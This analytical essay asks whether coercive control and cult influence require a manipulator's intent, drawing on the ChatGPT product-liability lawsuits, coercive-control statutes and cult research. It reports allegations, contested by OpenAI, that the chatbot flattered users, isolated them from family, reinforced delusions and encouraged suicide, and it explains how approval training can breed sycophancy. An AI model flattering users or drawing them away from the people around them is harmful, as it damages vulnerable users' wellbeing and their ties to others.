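# Do the concepts of cult influence and coercive control require someone who intends to manipulate?

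## Why do chatbots raise the question of intent?

Coercive control is a pattern of isolating, monitoring and regulating a person that takes away their freedom to run their own life. The term is used mainly in the study of domestic abuse. Writers on cults describe something similar, in which a leader or group draws a recruit away from family and friends until the recruit relies on the group for company and for their understanding of the world. Descriptions of both usually begin with the controller and what he wants from the victim. People now apply the same vocabulary to chatbots, which may not want anything from anyone.

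The best-known examples come from seven lawsuits that two American legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed in California state courts on 6 November 2025 against OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives their ages, which ranged from 17 to 48. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin survived and brought the other three suits themselves. Their lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025), attributes delusional disorders to ChatGPT and lists involuntary commitment, lost reputation and debt among the results. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim this happened even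 to people with no earlier mental health problems.

### The Shamblin case

The complaint by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, as summarised in McGuireWoods' *Product Liability & Mass Tort Monitor* (2025), describes a successful student from a loving family who first used ChatGPT for help with homework. The conversations went on for months. The parents allege that once ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, it drew on past conversations, mirrored their son's emotions and answered him with affection and flattery. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a page by the family's lawyers, says he became isolated, as he formed an intense relationship of trust with the program and grew distant from the people who loved him. In an exchange about his mother's birthday, the chatbot told him in effect that he owed nobody his presence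 because of a date on a calendar, according to TechCrunch's *ChatGPT told them they were special*, a news article of November 2025. The parents also allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to end his life, up to the moment of his death.

All of this comes from the plaintiffs, whose lawyers picked the quoted messages out of months of conversation and had no duty to include messages that point the other way. OpenAI contests liability. In an earlier suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, PolitiFact reported, the company called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility for the harm his parents alleged. In the San Francisco litigation, OpenAI argues that product liability law, which has stricter standards, does not apply because ChatGPT is a service and not a product.

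The litigation has grown, but no court appears to have ruled yet on whether the central allegations are true. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that twelve suits be handled jointly, including all seven from November. OpenAI supported the step and two of the other plaintiffs, including Adam Raine's father, opposed it, according to his order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By 1 December 2026 the group had reached 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

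### A cult leader without a plan

TechCrunch reported that in at least three of the seven suits, the chatbot explicitly encouraged users to cut off people close to them. In others, it reinforced a delusion that nobody else in the user's life shared, which can isolate a person just as well. Amanda Montell, a linguist who studies the rhetoric that draws people into cults, told TechCrunch that the chatbot's flattery resembled love-bombing, the intense affection cult leaders show recruits to win them over. She also spoke of a "folie à deux", the old psychiatric name for a delusion that two people share, with chatbot and user "whipping themselves up" together.

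Those two comparisons differ on whether they require intent. Love-bombing is a tactic used by someone who is trying to get something, whereas in a folie à deux both parties can be sincere and neither has to be manipulating the other.

Robert Evans, who hosts Behind the Bastards, a podcast about historical villains, said in *Part Two* (2026) of a story about chatbots as cult leaders that "there's no intentionality to the bot". In his account, chatbots reproduce the dynamics of a cult by accident. People want to feel special, to belong, and to know things that others do not. Cults use those wants to trap people, and chatbots came to play on them too because doing so makes users happy and keeps them using the product. Evans is a journalist and entertainer, not a psychologist, and he was reading other people's posts and articles aloud to a comedian. Still, his account is more exact than the word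 "accident" suggests. If a chatbot flatters people because flattery keeps them coming back, then the effect of the flattery helps explain why it happens, whereas the harm done by a falling roof tile does not explain why the tile fell.

So the conduct looks similar, but what produces it may differ. Suppose a boyfriend had sent Shamblin the message about the birthday because he wanted Shamblin to himself. That motive is the ordinary mark of control. If a therapist had sent the same words because she worried that her patient was exhausting himself with family duties, the advice might be bad, even disastrous, but few people would call it control. The sender's aim regarding the victim usually distinguishes the two cases. The chatbot may have had no aim, yet Shamblin still stayed away from his mother's birthday.

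### What the chatbot's training rewards

ChatGPT is an approval-trained system, meaning a model that its developers have adjusted to produce replies that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. Developers usually begin by training a language model to continue text, using an enormous quantity of it. People then compare alternative replies to the same message and mark which they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the first so that its replies score well with the second. Because people often like to hear that they are right, this training can make a model sycophantic even if nobody writes a rule telling it to flatter. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. A sycophantic chatbot praises a poor business plan, and it may accept a user's belief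 that he has discovered a new physics. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic.

Training of this kind creates an incentive, in the sense that a flattering reply would raise the reward, but an incentive is not yet an aim. The possibility that a chatbot has the incentive without the aim makes it hard to apply definitions written with abusive partners and gurus in mind. How the incentive might lead to controlling behaviour, and whether it could ever amount to an aim, are separate questions.

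### From intent down to effect

"Without intent" can mean several things, and lawyers and philosophers distinguish between them. Suppose Ana and Ben are flatmates. Ben makes fun of Ana's friends, Ana laughs, and over a winter she stops seeing them.

Ben may be joking in order to leave Ana with nobody but him. This is intent, which means acting in order to bring about a result. Or he may only want a laugh, but he has noticed that she keeps cancelling on people, suspects that he is the reason, and carries on. This is recklessness, which means going ahead while aware of a serious and unjustified risk of a result. Or he may have noticed nothing, though anyone else in the flat would have seen it from the same evidence. The law may then treat him as knowing what he ought to have known, which is called constructive knowledge. Finally, Ana may have hidden it so well that no reasonable flatmate could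 have guessed. She still loses her friends because of Ben's jokes, but without intent, recklessness or constructive knowledge on his part.

Ana goes through the same winter in all four versions, so a definition of control based on what happens to her will treat them alike. A definition that depends on facts about Ben will count only some of them as control, but it need not require intent. Someone who denies that control requires a plan may still require that the controller knew, or at least had the chance to know, what he was doing.

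The Shamblin suit has claims at almost every level of this ladder. All four suits over deaths cite a section of the California Penal Code on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Only the Shamblins add manslaughter, which in the form they invoke requires extreme carelessness with life but not an intent to kill. (The case is civil, and the manslaughter claim supports a claim of negligence.) Their claims of negligent design depend on what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Strict liability for a defective design is at the bottom, because it depends on whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury, not on the maker's state of mind. If OpenAI wins its argument about services, the families will lose these strict liability claims, which depend least on what anybody knew or meant.

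The lawyers also allege different degrees of intent. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, told reporters that the companies had made "deliberate design decisions" to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and then called them "reckless". These descriptions are consistent if they refer to different things, since a company can choose intimacy on purpose and merely run the risk of dependency. But in their memorandum asking for joint handling of the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers go further and allege that OpenAI's products "were designed to and did foster harmful psychological dependency". Chat logs can support the claim that the products had this effect, but to prove that it was the aim, the plaintiffs would need to show what people at OpenAI were trying to do.

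Attorneys general from eight American states have since made an allegation of the first kind, in a lawsuit they filed against OpenAI in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and build dependency. This inference from how the product behaves to what its maker wanted is weaker than it looks, because approval training can produce a model that flatters users whether or not anyone wanted it to.

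### Three questions that people run together

One question is what has to be true of an influence before it counts as coercive control or cult influence. Evidence about Shamblin's conversations can't answer this, because the question is about concepts. A mushroom can poison someone but can't murder them, because "murder" requires the killer to have a certain state of mind and "poison" does not. "Control" might have a similar requirement, or it might not.

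Whether the conversations harmed anyone is a separate, empirical question. The seven suits alone are weak evidence, because lawyers do not pick their clients at random and the plaintiffs' own memorandum cites a figure of over 700 million weekly users for August 2025. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* notes that "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop in long conversations with chatbots, is not a formal diagnosis. Adele Lopez, who wrote about the phenomenon on the online forum LessWrong in September 2025, looked for posts by people who believed they had awakened a mind inside their chatbot. According to Behind the Bastards, she found none that fitted the pattern before late January 2025, and most of the cases she found began with GPT-4o. This timing suggests that changes in the product made a difference. But many of these people also wrote of heavy drug use, an interest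 in the occult, or mental illness in themselves or their families, so the posts cannot show how they would have fared without a chatbot. The plaintiffs' claim about users with no such history is stronger, but they have yet to prove it.

Evans finds no intention in the chatbot, but he traces the trouble to a series of decisions by the people who make chatbots, so he can consistently blame them. He also mentions a warning that would matter to a lawyer arguing constructive knowledge, meaning that the makers should have known of the risk. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Østergaard wrote in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that talking to lifelike chatbots seemed likely to fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis.

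Whether a chatbot's design was defective, whether anyone controlled the user, and whether the company could have foreseen the harm are separate questions. A jury could hold OpenAI liable for a defective design without deciding that anyone controlled Zane Shamblin, much as it might hold a manufacturer liable for a faulty heater. It could also accept that ChatGPT did to him what a controlling partner does, and still find that nobody at the company could reasonably have foreseen it. People who start from the harm tend to infer that there must have been a manipulator, while those who start from the lack of a manipulator tend to conclude that no coercive control took place. Neither conclusion follows until we know whether coercive control requires a manipulator.

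## Does coercive control require an intention to control?

Evan Stark, an American sociologist, gave the study of coercive control its present form in his book *Coercive Control* (2007), which describes how men entrap women in personal life. He summarised his account for the English Court of Appeal in 2019, in the case of Sally Challen, who had killed her husband after years of abuse. He explained that abusers use many tactics over a long time "to subjugate or dominate a partner, rather than merely to hurt them physically". Wiener (2024), in *Defining Coercive Control in Law*, quotes this evidence and says more bluntly that the abuser's desire to control his partner gives meaning to everything he does.

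In Stark's account, coercive control has a purpose, because people use its tactics to dominate someone. He likens it to kidnapping and hostage-taking, which are deliberate acts. But he has also described it from the victim's side. In 2019, he and Marianne Hester called it a "condition of unfreedom that is experienced as entrapment", and a person can be in that condition without anyone having wanted it. For example, a caretaker who locks a library for the night may trap a reader he never saw.

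Wiener has good reason to put the purpose first, because the behaviours vary so much that little else connects them. She interviewed survivors and the people who advise them, and one adviser described a woman whose husband strangled her almost to death with a bathroom towel on their honeymoon. He never used physical violence on her again, but for the next six years, whenever there was tension, he put a towel on the table and she gave in. An observer who didn't know about the honeymoon would have seen him put out a towel but would not have recognised the threat. Wiener argues that police will misjudge such incidents if they consider each one separately, because the strategy explains them.

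The towel example does show that threats depend on intention. If the husband had once fetched a towel because he had spilled his tea, his wife might still have given in, but he would not have threatened her. Isolation doesn't depend on intention in this way, since a woman whose friends have stopped calling is isolated whether or not anybody arranged it. Stark's account centers on fear and demands, and people usually make demands on purpose, which may explain why he finds intention in the cases he studies. This leaves open whether isolation and dependence could amount to control when nobody meant to produce them.

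*Coercive Control in Intimate Partner Violence* (Hamberger, Larsen and Lehrner, 2017) reviews the definitions researchers use and identifies three features: the abuser has an intention or goal, the victim sees the behaviour as negative, and the abuser gets his way through a credible threat. The paper also distinguishes intention from motivation. For example, a man may intend to keep his wife at home, and his motive may be jealousy or fear for her safety.

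Questionnaires are a poor guide to whether a partner intends to control. Richard Tolman's Psychological Maltreatment of Women Inventory asks a woman how often her partner did things like monitor her time or try to keep her from her family. The Women's Experience with Battering scale asks how the relationship feels to her, for instance whether she feels unsafe in her own home. Some of Tolman's wording, such as "try", implies a purpose, but the answers come from the woman, who sees what her partner does and has to infer what he wants. With human partners that inference is usually sound, because what a man does repeatedly for years is good evidence of what he wants, but her score would be the same if he wanted something else.

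### An intention to do what?

In a hypothetical case, Tom sincerely believes that his partner Ruth's friends are bad for her. They drink too much, and he thinks they laugh at her behind her back. For two years he argues with her before she goes out to meet them, repeats the worst things he has heard about them, hides their messages, and books weekends away that clash with their birthdays. He never threatens her. Ruth stops seeing them. She cries a lot, sleeps badly and gives up the choir she went to with them. Tom notices, and thinks it will pass and she will be better off.

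Whether Tom has the intention that coercive control requires depends on what it has to be an intention to do. He certainly intends to separate Ruth from her friends. He does not intend to harm her, since he thinks he is rescuing her. Whether he intends her to depend on him, or to obey him, is harder to say, and he may not know himself. Two definitions can both demand "intent" and still disagree about Tom, because they demand different intentions. (Courts that undo gifts for undue influence and philosophers who write about manipulation have versions of this problem too.)

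In 2012 the British government adopted a new working definition of domestic abuse for its departments and the police. Wiener reports that Stark himself wrote its account of controlling behaviour, the wording that has caused most of the trouble in England. It describes acts "designed to make a person subordinate and/or dependent" by isolating them from support, among other means. Under that wording, Tom must intend to make Ruth subordinate or dependent by isolating her, and intending only to isolate her is not enough. The same definition describes coercive behaviour as threats, humiliation or other abuse "used to harm, punish, or frighten" the victim, which is even further from anything Tom wants.

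### Four criminal offences

Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, which created the offence in England and Wales, contains neither phrase. It applies to someone who repeatedly or continuously engages in controlling or coercive behaviour towards a person with whom they are "personally connected". The behaviour is an offence if it has a serious effect on the victim and the offender knows or ought to know that it will. A serious effect is either fear of violence on at least two occasions, or serious alarm or distress that has a substantial adverse effect on the victim's usual day-to-day activities. Because it is enough that Tom ought to know the effect of his behaviour, he can commit the offence without wanting Ruth's distress or even noticing it.

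A defendant has a defence if he believed he was acting in the victim's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances, but not if it made the victim fear violence. Once he has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The offence seems to cover more than people who meant harm, because otherwise hardly anyone who needed this defence could use it.

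A court could still read a requirement of intention into the words "controlling or coercive", which the Act leaves undefined. Wangmann, in *Criminalising Coercive Control in New South Wales* (2024), quotes what the trial judge told the jury in *R v Chilvers*, an English case. They could call the defendant's behaviour controlling or coercive if it was "designed or intended" to compel the victim to behave in a particular way, or to maintain control over her. The judge told jurors what would be enough, not what was necessary, but a juror could easily take this for a definition. On that reading, section 76 requires a purpose, and "ought to know" applies only to the effects.

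Under Part 1 of the Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018, behaviour towards a partner is abusive if its purpose is to produce one of several listed effects, or if a reasonable person would think it likely to produce one. These effects include making the partner dependent, isolating them from friends, and controlling or monitoring their daily activities. Behaviour can therefore be abusive even if the person has no such purpose. To convict, though, the court must also find that a reasonable person would think the behaviour likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and that the accused intended such harm or was reckless about it. Psychological harm includes fear, alarm and distress.

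The Scottish Government's *Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 Explanatory Notes* (2018) give the example of someone who persistently demeans a partner and then claims to have meant no harm. A court may conclude that this person was at least reckless. The Act does not define recklessness. If the word has its usual sense, Tom would probably count as reckless, because he saw Ruth crying and carried on. A man who had really noticed nothing would be less likely to be convicted in Scotland than in England, where it is enough that he should have noticed.

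New South Wales has the strictest mental element of these laws. Under the *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022*, an adult must intend the course of conduct "to coerce or control" a current or former intimate partner. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners*, a set of suggested jury directions, explains that to control someone is to restrain, direct or dominate them. Jurors may infer the intention from what the accused did, and the prosecution need not prove that he intended each separate act to have that effect. Tom may still fare no better under this law than under the others, because he intends to direct whom Ruth sees, even though he means well. His good motives help him only if he can also claim that his conduct was reasonable.

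New South Wales limited its coercive control offence to intentional conduct for practical reasons, not because of a theory about what coercive control is. The government's July 2022 draft bill also covered recklessness. Wangmann reports that ministers removed it mainly because they feared that police would mistake victims for offenders and that the offence would add to the already high imprisonment of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. A legislator could share these fears and still believe that people often control their partners recklessly. Parliament required later reviews of the offence to consider restoring recklessness.

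Practical considerations also explain why other places require less than intention. English judges whom Wiener interviewed thought convictions would have been extremely difficult if prosecutors had to prove intention. In the Scottish consultation, some respondents worried that an offence covering recklessness as well as such a wide range of behaviour would leave people unsure what was criminal. Others replied that many abusers would claim not to have intended the harm. These are serious arguments about how to write a criminal offence, but weak evidence about what "control" means.

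Section 39 of Ireland's Domestic Violence Act 2018 (*Offence of coercive control*, Irish Statute Book) applies to a person who "knowingly and persistently" engages in controlling or coercive behaviour. The text does not make clear whether the person must know only what they are doing or also that it is controlling. Tom meets the first requirement, but he may not meet the second, because he thinks of his behaviour as protection. This matters because the section has no defence for people who act in their partner's best interests.

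### Likely harm and actual harm

In Scotland and New South Wales, the prosecution has to show only that a reasonable person would have thought the relevant harm likely, whether or not the victim suffered it. Section 76 requires the serious effect to have occurred. The Irish offence requires both that a serious effect occurred and that a reasonable person would consider such an effect likely.

If the law requires proof of an actual effect on the victim, a man may escape conviction because his victim is strong. Wangmann, drawing on Wiener's research, reports acquittals in England in which the defendant behaved disgracefully but the court could not find the required effect because the victim was "a strong and capable woman".

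The same test may fail when the control has worked completely. Suppose after two years Ruth comes to agree with Tom. She now thinks her friends were bad for her and is grateful to him. Section 76 may then not apply, because she feels no serious alarm or distress. One of the advisers Wiener interviewed described similar victims, who had come to believe what their abusers told them about themselves, to the point where they found it hard to see the man as guilty of a crime.

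The history of section 76 helps explain the gap. Wiener (2022), in *The Serious Crime Act 2015, s 76*, traces its wording to a stalking offence that Parliament created in 2012. The Home Office illustrated the "substantial adverse effect" of stalking with victims who change their route to work, move house, or have friends collect the children from school. People do these things to get away from someone, so the examples are a poor guide to a woman who still lives with the man and has begun to see her life as he sees it. Wiener thinks the offence should not be defined by the victim's response at all, and prefers the Scottish law, which Stark called a "gold standard".

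A test of likely harm leaves out people who suffer in ways that nobody could have foreseen, as Ana did in the version of her winter where she hid everything from her flatmate Ben. The Scottish notes reduce this problem, because the court considers what was likely to harm this particular partner, including any vulnerability, rather than an average person. The test also allows a court to convict a man whose partner sees whom she likes and does as she pleases, if his behaviour would probably have stopped her. That makes sense if the law aims to deter dangerous conduct, but because she remains free, it is less convincing as an account of what it means to control someone.

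### The dispute in the family courts

English judges have disagreed about the 2012 wording in family cases, which are not criminal trials. When separated parents are in court over a child and one alleges abuse, judges follow rules called Practice Direction 12J, which kept the phrase "designed to". In a judgment on one such case, published in January 2022, Judge Dancey took the view that controlling or coercive behaviour "does require an element of intent" to bring about its harmful effects. The remark did not decide the case, because he did not believe the mother's allegations of control.

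Lucy Reed, a family lawyer, replied within days in Pink Tape's *Defining coercive or controlling behaviour* (2022). In the cases she sees, many abusers accept at least some of what they did but think it was normal or that the woman overreacted. Such a man can be as dangerous as one who acts deliberately, so a definition that excludes him doesn't help a judge decide what is safe for a child. Reed would have judges look first at the impact of the behaviour, and then at the man's state of mind when they consider how likely he is to continue and whether anyone can get him to stop.

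Reed also had a legal argument. Since October 2021 the practice direction has used the definition of domestic abuse in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021, which mentions controlling or coercive behaviour but does not define it. The only statute Reed knew of that goes further is the one containing section 76, under which it is enough that the abuser ought to have known of the effect. The government developed that offence from the same 2012 definition, so the words "designed to" evidently did not rule out abusers who fail to see the harm they do. The Court of Appeal has warned family judges against importing concepts from criminal law, but Reed would borrow only the general shape of the offence, not its defences or burdens of proof.

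This works well against Judge Dancey's reading, which treated an aim to make someone dependent as an aim to harm them. A man who sets out to make his wife obey him because he thinks it is for her own good fits the practice direction's definition. But most of Reed's argument concerns people who do not see the harm they do, and such people often know what they are trying to get. A husband who thinks his rules are reasonable still wants his wife to follow them. The official guidance on section 76, which Reed quotes, calls controlling behaviour "a purposeful pattern", and a man can act with a purpose without seeing the harm he does.

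Reed further suggests that judges could include behaviour with no controlling purpose at all by reading "designed to" as meaning only that the behaviour was likely to have the harmful effect and that a reasonable person would know this. A judge might accept that reading given the practice direction's purpose, but it is far from the ordinary meaning of "designed".

Reed also fears that a literal reading would require judges to disregard unintended control entirely. That seems too strong. Judge Dancey was contrasting controlling behaviour with domestic abuse in a wider sense, and he found that the father had abused the mother emotionally and psychologically by hiding his HIV status for years. A judge who found no intention to control could record the harm in the same way. Reed is more convincing when she says that the label matters, because public funding and special arrangements in court depend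 on terminology and survivors want an accurate name for what happened to them.

More senior judges had left room for both views. In the appeal *GK v PR* (2021), Mr Justice Peel refused to require intentional misconduct for a finding of abuse. Judge Dancey disagreed and pointed out that the precedent Peel cited concerned a different kind of court order. Lord Justice Peter Jackson had written in 2017 that much would depend on both the perpetrator's intention and the harmful impact, and the Court of Appeal quoted him with approval in 2021. That makes intention relevant without making it necessary. When the 2021 Act was still a bill, David Burrows, who writes on family law, argued that there could surely be no crime of coercion without guilty intent, though he thought the position in family cases was unsettled. He was right about family cases, but the words "ought to know" in section 76 count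 against his view of the crime.

### The sincere partner under each test

Tom's best chance in the criminal courts is to show that he acted reasonably. He might succeed if Ruth were recovering from alcoholism and her friends were her old drinking companions. The Scottish notes give almost the same example, in which someone keeps a partner in recovery away from certain people. The table assumes instead that Ruth has no such problem and that the court thinks it unreasonable to hide her messages. It gives the probable results, first if she is seriously distressed and then if she has come to agree with him.

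| Test | State of mind required | If Ruth is distressed | If Ruth comes to agree with Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark's account | Aim to dominate | Doubtful: he wants her friends gone and she does not fear him | Doubtful for the same reason |
| England and Wales | Knew or ought to have known of the serious effect | Probably guilty, if the distress disrupts her daily life | Probably not guilty: no serious alarm or distress |
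| Scotland | Intention or recklessness as to harm | Probably guilty: he saw her distress and carried on | Possibly guilty, if he knew he was risking distress and it was likely |
| New South Wales | Intention to coerce or control | Probably guilty, if serious impact on her daily life was likely | Probably guilty on the same condition |
| Ireland | "Knowingly" | Depends on whether he must know that the behaviour is controlling | Probably not guilty: no serious effect |
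| Judge Dancey | Intention to bring about the harmful effects | Not controlling, though perhaps emotionally abusive | Not controlling |
| Reed | Ought to have known of the impact | Controlling | Unclear: the judge would have to find a harm that Ruth does not feel |

Tom's sincerity helps him most under Judge Dancey's test, the only one that plainly requires him to want the harm. Under the others, it usually matters more whether he wanted to direct her life or should have seen how he was affecting it.

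### A chatbot in his place

Now suppose Ruth lives alone, and over the same two years a chatbot talks her out of her friendships. It agrees when she complains about her friends, tells her she deserves better, and is available whenever they are not. Assume for the moment that it has no aims regarding her.

None of the four offences covers this, and the first two reasons don't concern intention. Only a person can commit them, and in New South Wales only an individual aged 18 or over. The offender and victim must also be partners or former partners or, in England and Wales, relatives or parents of the same child. Some users call a chatbot their partner, and in New South Wales an intimate relationship need not be sexual. But the English and Scottish laws refer to people in an intimate personal relationship "with each other", and a court is unlikely to find that between a woman and a program.

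Many people fall outside these laws for the same reason. Ben commits none of these offences, even in the version where he deliberately drives Ana's friends away, because he is neither her relative nor her partner. The same is true of a guru with no family or romantic tie to his follower. So the fact that a chatbot cannot commit these offences is not evidence that control requires an intention.

The absence of threats from the chatbot doesn't settle the question either. Under the law in England and Ireland, serious distress can take the place of fear. In New South Wales, a serious impact on everyday activities can do so, and in Scotland likely psychological harm is enough. Threats matter more in Stark's account, in which the abuser gets compliance by frightening his victim and taking away what she would need to refuse. A chatbot can't control Ruth's money or stop her leaving the house, and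 she can close the app. But a man who could only send her kind messages would also lack power over her, even if he intended to dominate her.

That leaves the mental elements. If the chatbot has no aims, it cannot have the intention that New South Wales requires. It also cannot meet either half of the Scottish requirement if recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and it seems unable to act "knowingly" in the Irish sense. The English standard is less clear. What someone ought to know depends on what a reasonable person with the same information would know, and two years of Ruth's messages contain a lot of information. We could apply that test to a chatbot without deciding whether it knows anything. That may be a reason to distrust the test here, because when we hold people to what they ought to have known, we assume they could have paid attention.

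Of the definitions, a chatbot comes closest to meeting the Scottish definition of abusive behaviour, considered separately from the offence. A reasonable person could think the chatbot's messages likely to isolate Ruth from her friends and make her dependent on it, and the definition does not require that anyone wanted this.

Suppose instead that Ruth has a boyfriend abroad who can't be bothered to write to her, so he pastes her messages into a chatbot and sends back whatever it produces. The chatbot wrote the words that cut her off from her friends, but a person sent them, and he is her partner, so the earlier complications about persons and relationships don't arise. He has no view about her friends. In New South Wales he commits no offence because he doesn't intend to control her. In England, if her messages show her sinking into serious distress, he ought to have known, because he had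 them all. He may then be guilty unless the jury takes "controlling" to imply a purpose. In Scotland a court could find him reckless if he read the messages and carried on. Recklessness would be harder to find if he never looked, even though he may have cut Ruth off from her friends as thoroughly as Tom did.

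## Does a cult require a leader who means to manipulate?

In an abusive relationship, the intention in question is clearly the abuser's. But the pressure on a cult recruit may come from a founder she has never met, officials who believe everything he says, and recruits who joined a month before her. These people may want different things, so anyone who defines cult influence as requiring an intention to manipulate also has to specify whose intention counts.

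Most writers on the subject start from thought reform, Robert Jay Lifton's name for a systematic attempt to change a person's beliefs and identity by controlling their surroundings. Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong in the 1950s, 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese, who had been through Communist prisons or "revolutionary universities" in China. His *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) sets out eight features for judging whether an environment resembles brainwashing. The people in charge control what members see, hear and say to each other ("milieu control"), and they stage experiences that seem spontaneous ("mystical manipulation"). They divide the world into pure and impure, extract confessions, and treat their doctrine as both sacred and scientific. Stock phrases replace difficult questions, doctrine overrides what members have experienced,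 and outsiders lose their right to exist, sometimes literally.

Mystical manipulation is the feature that most clearly requires a planner. Lifton says it starts "from above" and provokes feelings and behaviour that appear to have arisen by themselves, which he calls "planned spontaneity". But the planners he describes sincerely believe that history or God has chosen them for a mission, and that the mission makes manipulation a duty. Like Tom, they intend to direct someone's life and believe they are rescuing her.

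Other people's summaries of Lifton leave some of this out. In *Dr. Robert J. Lifton's Eight Criteria for Thought Control*, a short list on a college website, leaders orchestrate experiences to demonstrate their divine authority, which then lets them reinterpret events as they wish. A reader who knew only this version might think a cult leader has to be a fraud.

Lifton also says that thought reform has a momentum "not always bound by the interests of the program's directors". Some of it comes from recruits who have stopped trusting the group but see no way out. They learn to anticipate what the people above them want, and they join in manipulating others because it is safer than holding back. Lifton finds most of his features of thought reform in McCarthyism, the American campaign against supposed Communists in the early 1950s, which lacked the organisation of a thought reform programme.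 Senator McCarthy and his allies certainly meant to ruin people, so this is not an example of control without intent, but it suggests that the features can appear together without anyone having designed the whole.

### Where later definitions put the aim

Edgar Schein, a social psychologist who studied Americans held in China, published *Coercive Persuasion* with two colleagues in the same year as Lifton's book. He preferred that phrase to "brainwashing" because it describes what happened, which is that captors tried to persuade prisoners who couldn't leave. Schein divided the process into three stages, in which a prisoner's old view of himself breaks down, he takes up a new one, and the people around him confirm it. None of these stages requires a plan. A divorce, for example, can also break down someone's view of himself. But the word "persuasion" implies that the captors had a purpose,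 while "coercive" refers to the confinement.

But much of the pressure came from fellow prisoners, who could be released only if they showed that the newcomer was making progress. A cellmate who shouted at him for hours may have had no interest in his beliefs.

American writers of the 1980s applied these ideas to religious groups, and most still assumed that someone planned the influence. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*, a paper by the psychologist Margaret Singer and Richard Ofshe, refers to "coordinated programs of coercive influence". A 1986 definition by the psychiatrist Louis Jolyon West and the psychologist Michael Langone went further. They wrote that a cult of the "totalist type" shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing and uses unethical techniques of persuasion and control, such as isolating members from former friends and family, managing information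 and promoting total dependency. These techniques are "designed to advance the goals of the group's leaders", to the actual or possible detriment of members, their families or the community.

West and Langone's definition uses the phrase "designed to", which causes the same difficulty here as in the British government's 2012 wording on domestic abuse. The leader must have goals that the techniques serve, but he need not want the harm, which only has to be possible. A preacher who isolates his followers to save their souls has a goal that the isolation advances, so the definition covers sincere leaders as well as swindlers. It does not cover a group with no leaders, or one whose members become isolated in a way that serves nobody's goals.

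Lifton himself moved closer to this in a 1981 article. By his definition there, a cult must have a charismatic leader whom members increasingly worship, a process of thought reform, and exploitation of the members by the leader and those around him.

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist who defended the idea of brainwashing after many of his colleagues had dropped it, defined it as a set of interactions in which a charismatic group aims to turn an isolated member into a "deployable agent", someone who carries out the group's wishes against his own interests, even when nobody is watching. Zablocki thought the concept explained why members stay, not why they join. Leaving would mean losing their friends, their beliefs and much of who they are. Members would face those losses whether or not anyone intended them, so his explanation would still work if his definition left out the group's goal.

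In *Robert Jay Lifton’s Eight Criteria of Thought Reform*, Steven Hassan, a former member of the Unification Church who now counsels people leaving such groups, urges everyone to learn Lifton's list. His own BITE model sorts the signs of a cult into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A group need not show all of them. Hassan's test is whether their overall effect is to make a person dependent on, and obedient to, a leader or cause. This comes close to defining a cult by its effects, although some of his signs, such as deliberately withholding information, are things people can only do on purpose.

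The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5 (2013), goes furthest toward identifying cult influence by its effects. It lists identity disturbance caused by long and intense coercive persuasion as an example of a dissociative disorder. Patients show "prolonged changes in, or conscious questioning of, their identity", which a psychiatrist can establish without knowing a leader's motives. But the entry also requires that coercive persuasion caused the disturbance. The manual doesn't define that term, and its examples are brainwashing, torture, political imprisonment and recruitment by cults, all of which people normally do deliberately. If a patient came to doubt who he was after six months with a chatbot, a psychiatrist could use the manual to describe his condition, but she would have to decide for herself whether anything had coerced him.

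### Groups that nobody planned

Sociologists of religion often use "cult" for any new and unconventional religion, harmful or not. *Cult Formation* (Bainbridge and Stark, 1979) draws on accounts of many such groups to describe three ways they begin. All three depend on what it calls compensators, promises of something people want but can't get or can't check, such as life after death. People exchange these for money, obedience or affection.

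In the psychopathology model, the founder has a mental breakdown and comes out of it with a revelation that makes sense of his troubles. The revelation catches on because other people have similar troubles. The entrepreneur model treats a cult as a business. The founder consciously develops a religion for the rewards that followers may give him. He has often belonged to another cult and seen how profitable one can be. In the subculture-evolution model, there may be no founder at all. A small group sets out to achieve something difficult, fails, and consoles itself with ideas that grow stranger as the members spend more time together.

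Of the founders in Bainbridge and Stark's models, only the entrepreneur has to be a schemer. But a deluded founder can also control people on purpose, as when a man who sincerely believes he is the Messiah tells his followers to leave their wives. Control that nobody intends could arise only from the third model, in which a group drifts into a new religion. Since the models explain only where new religions come from, the group would also have to drift into controlling its members.

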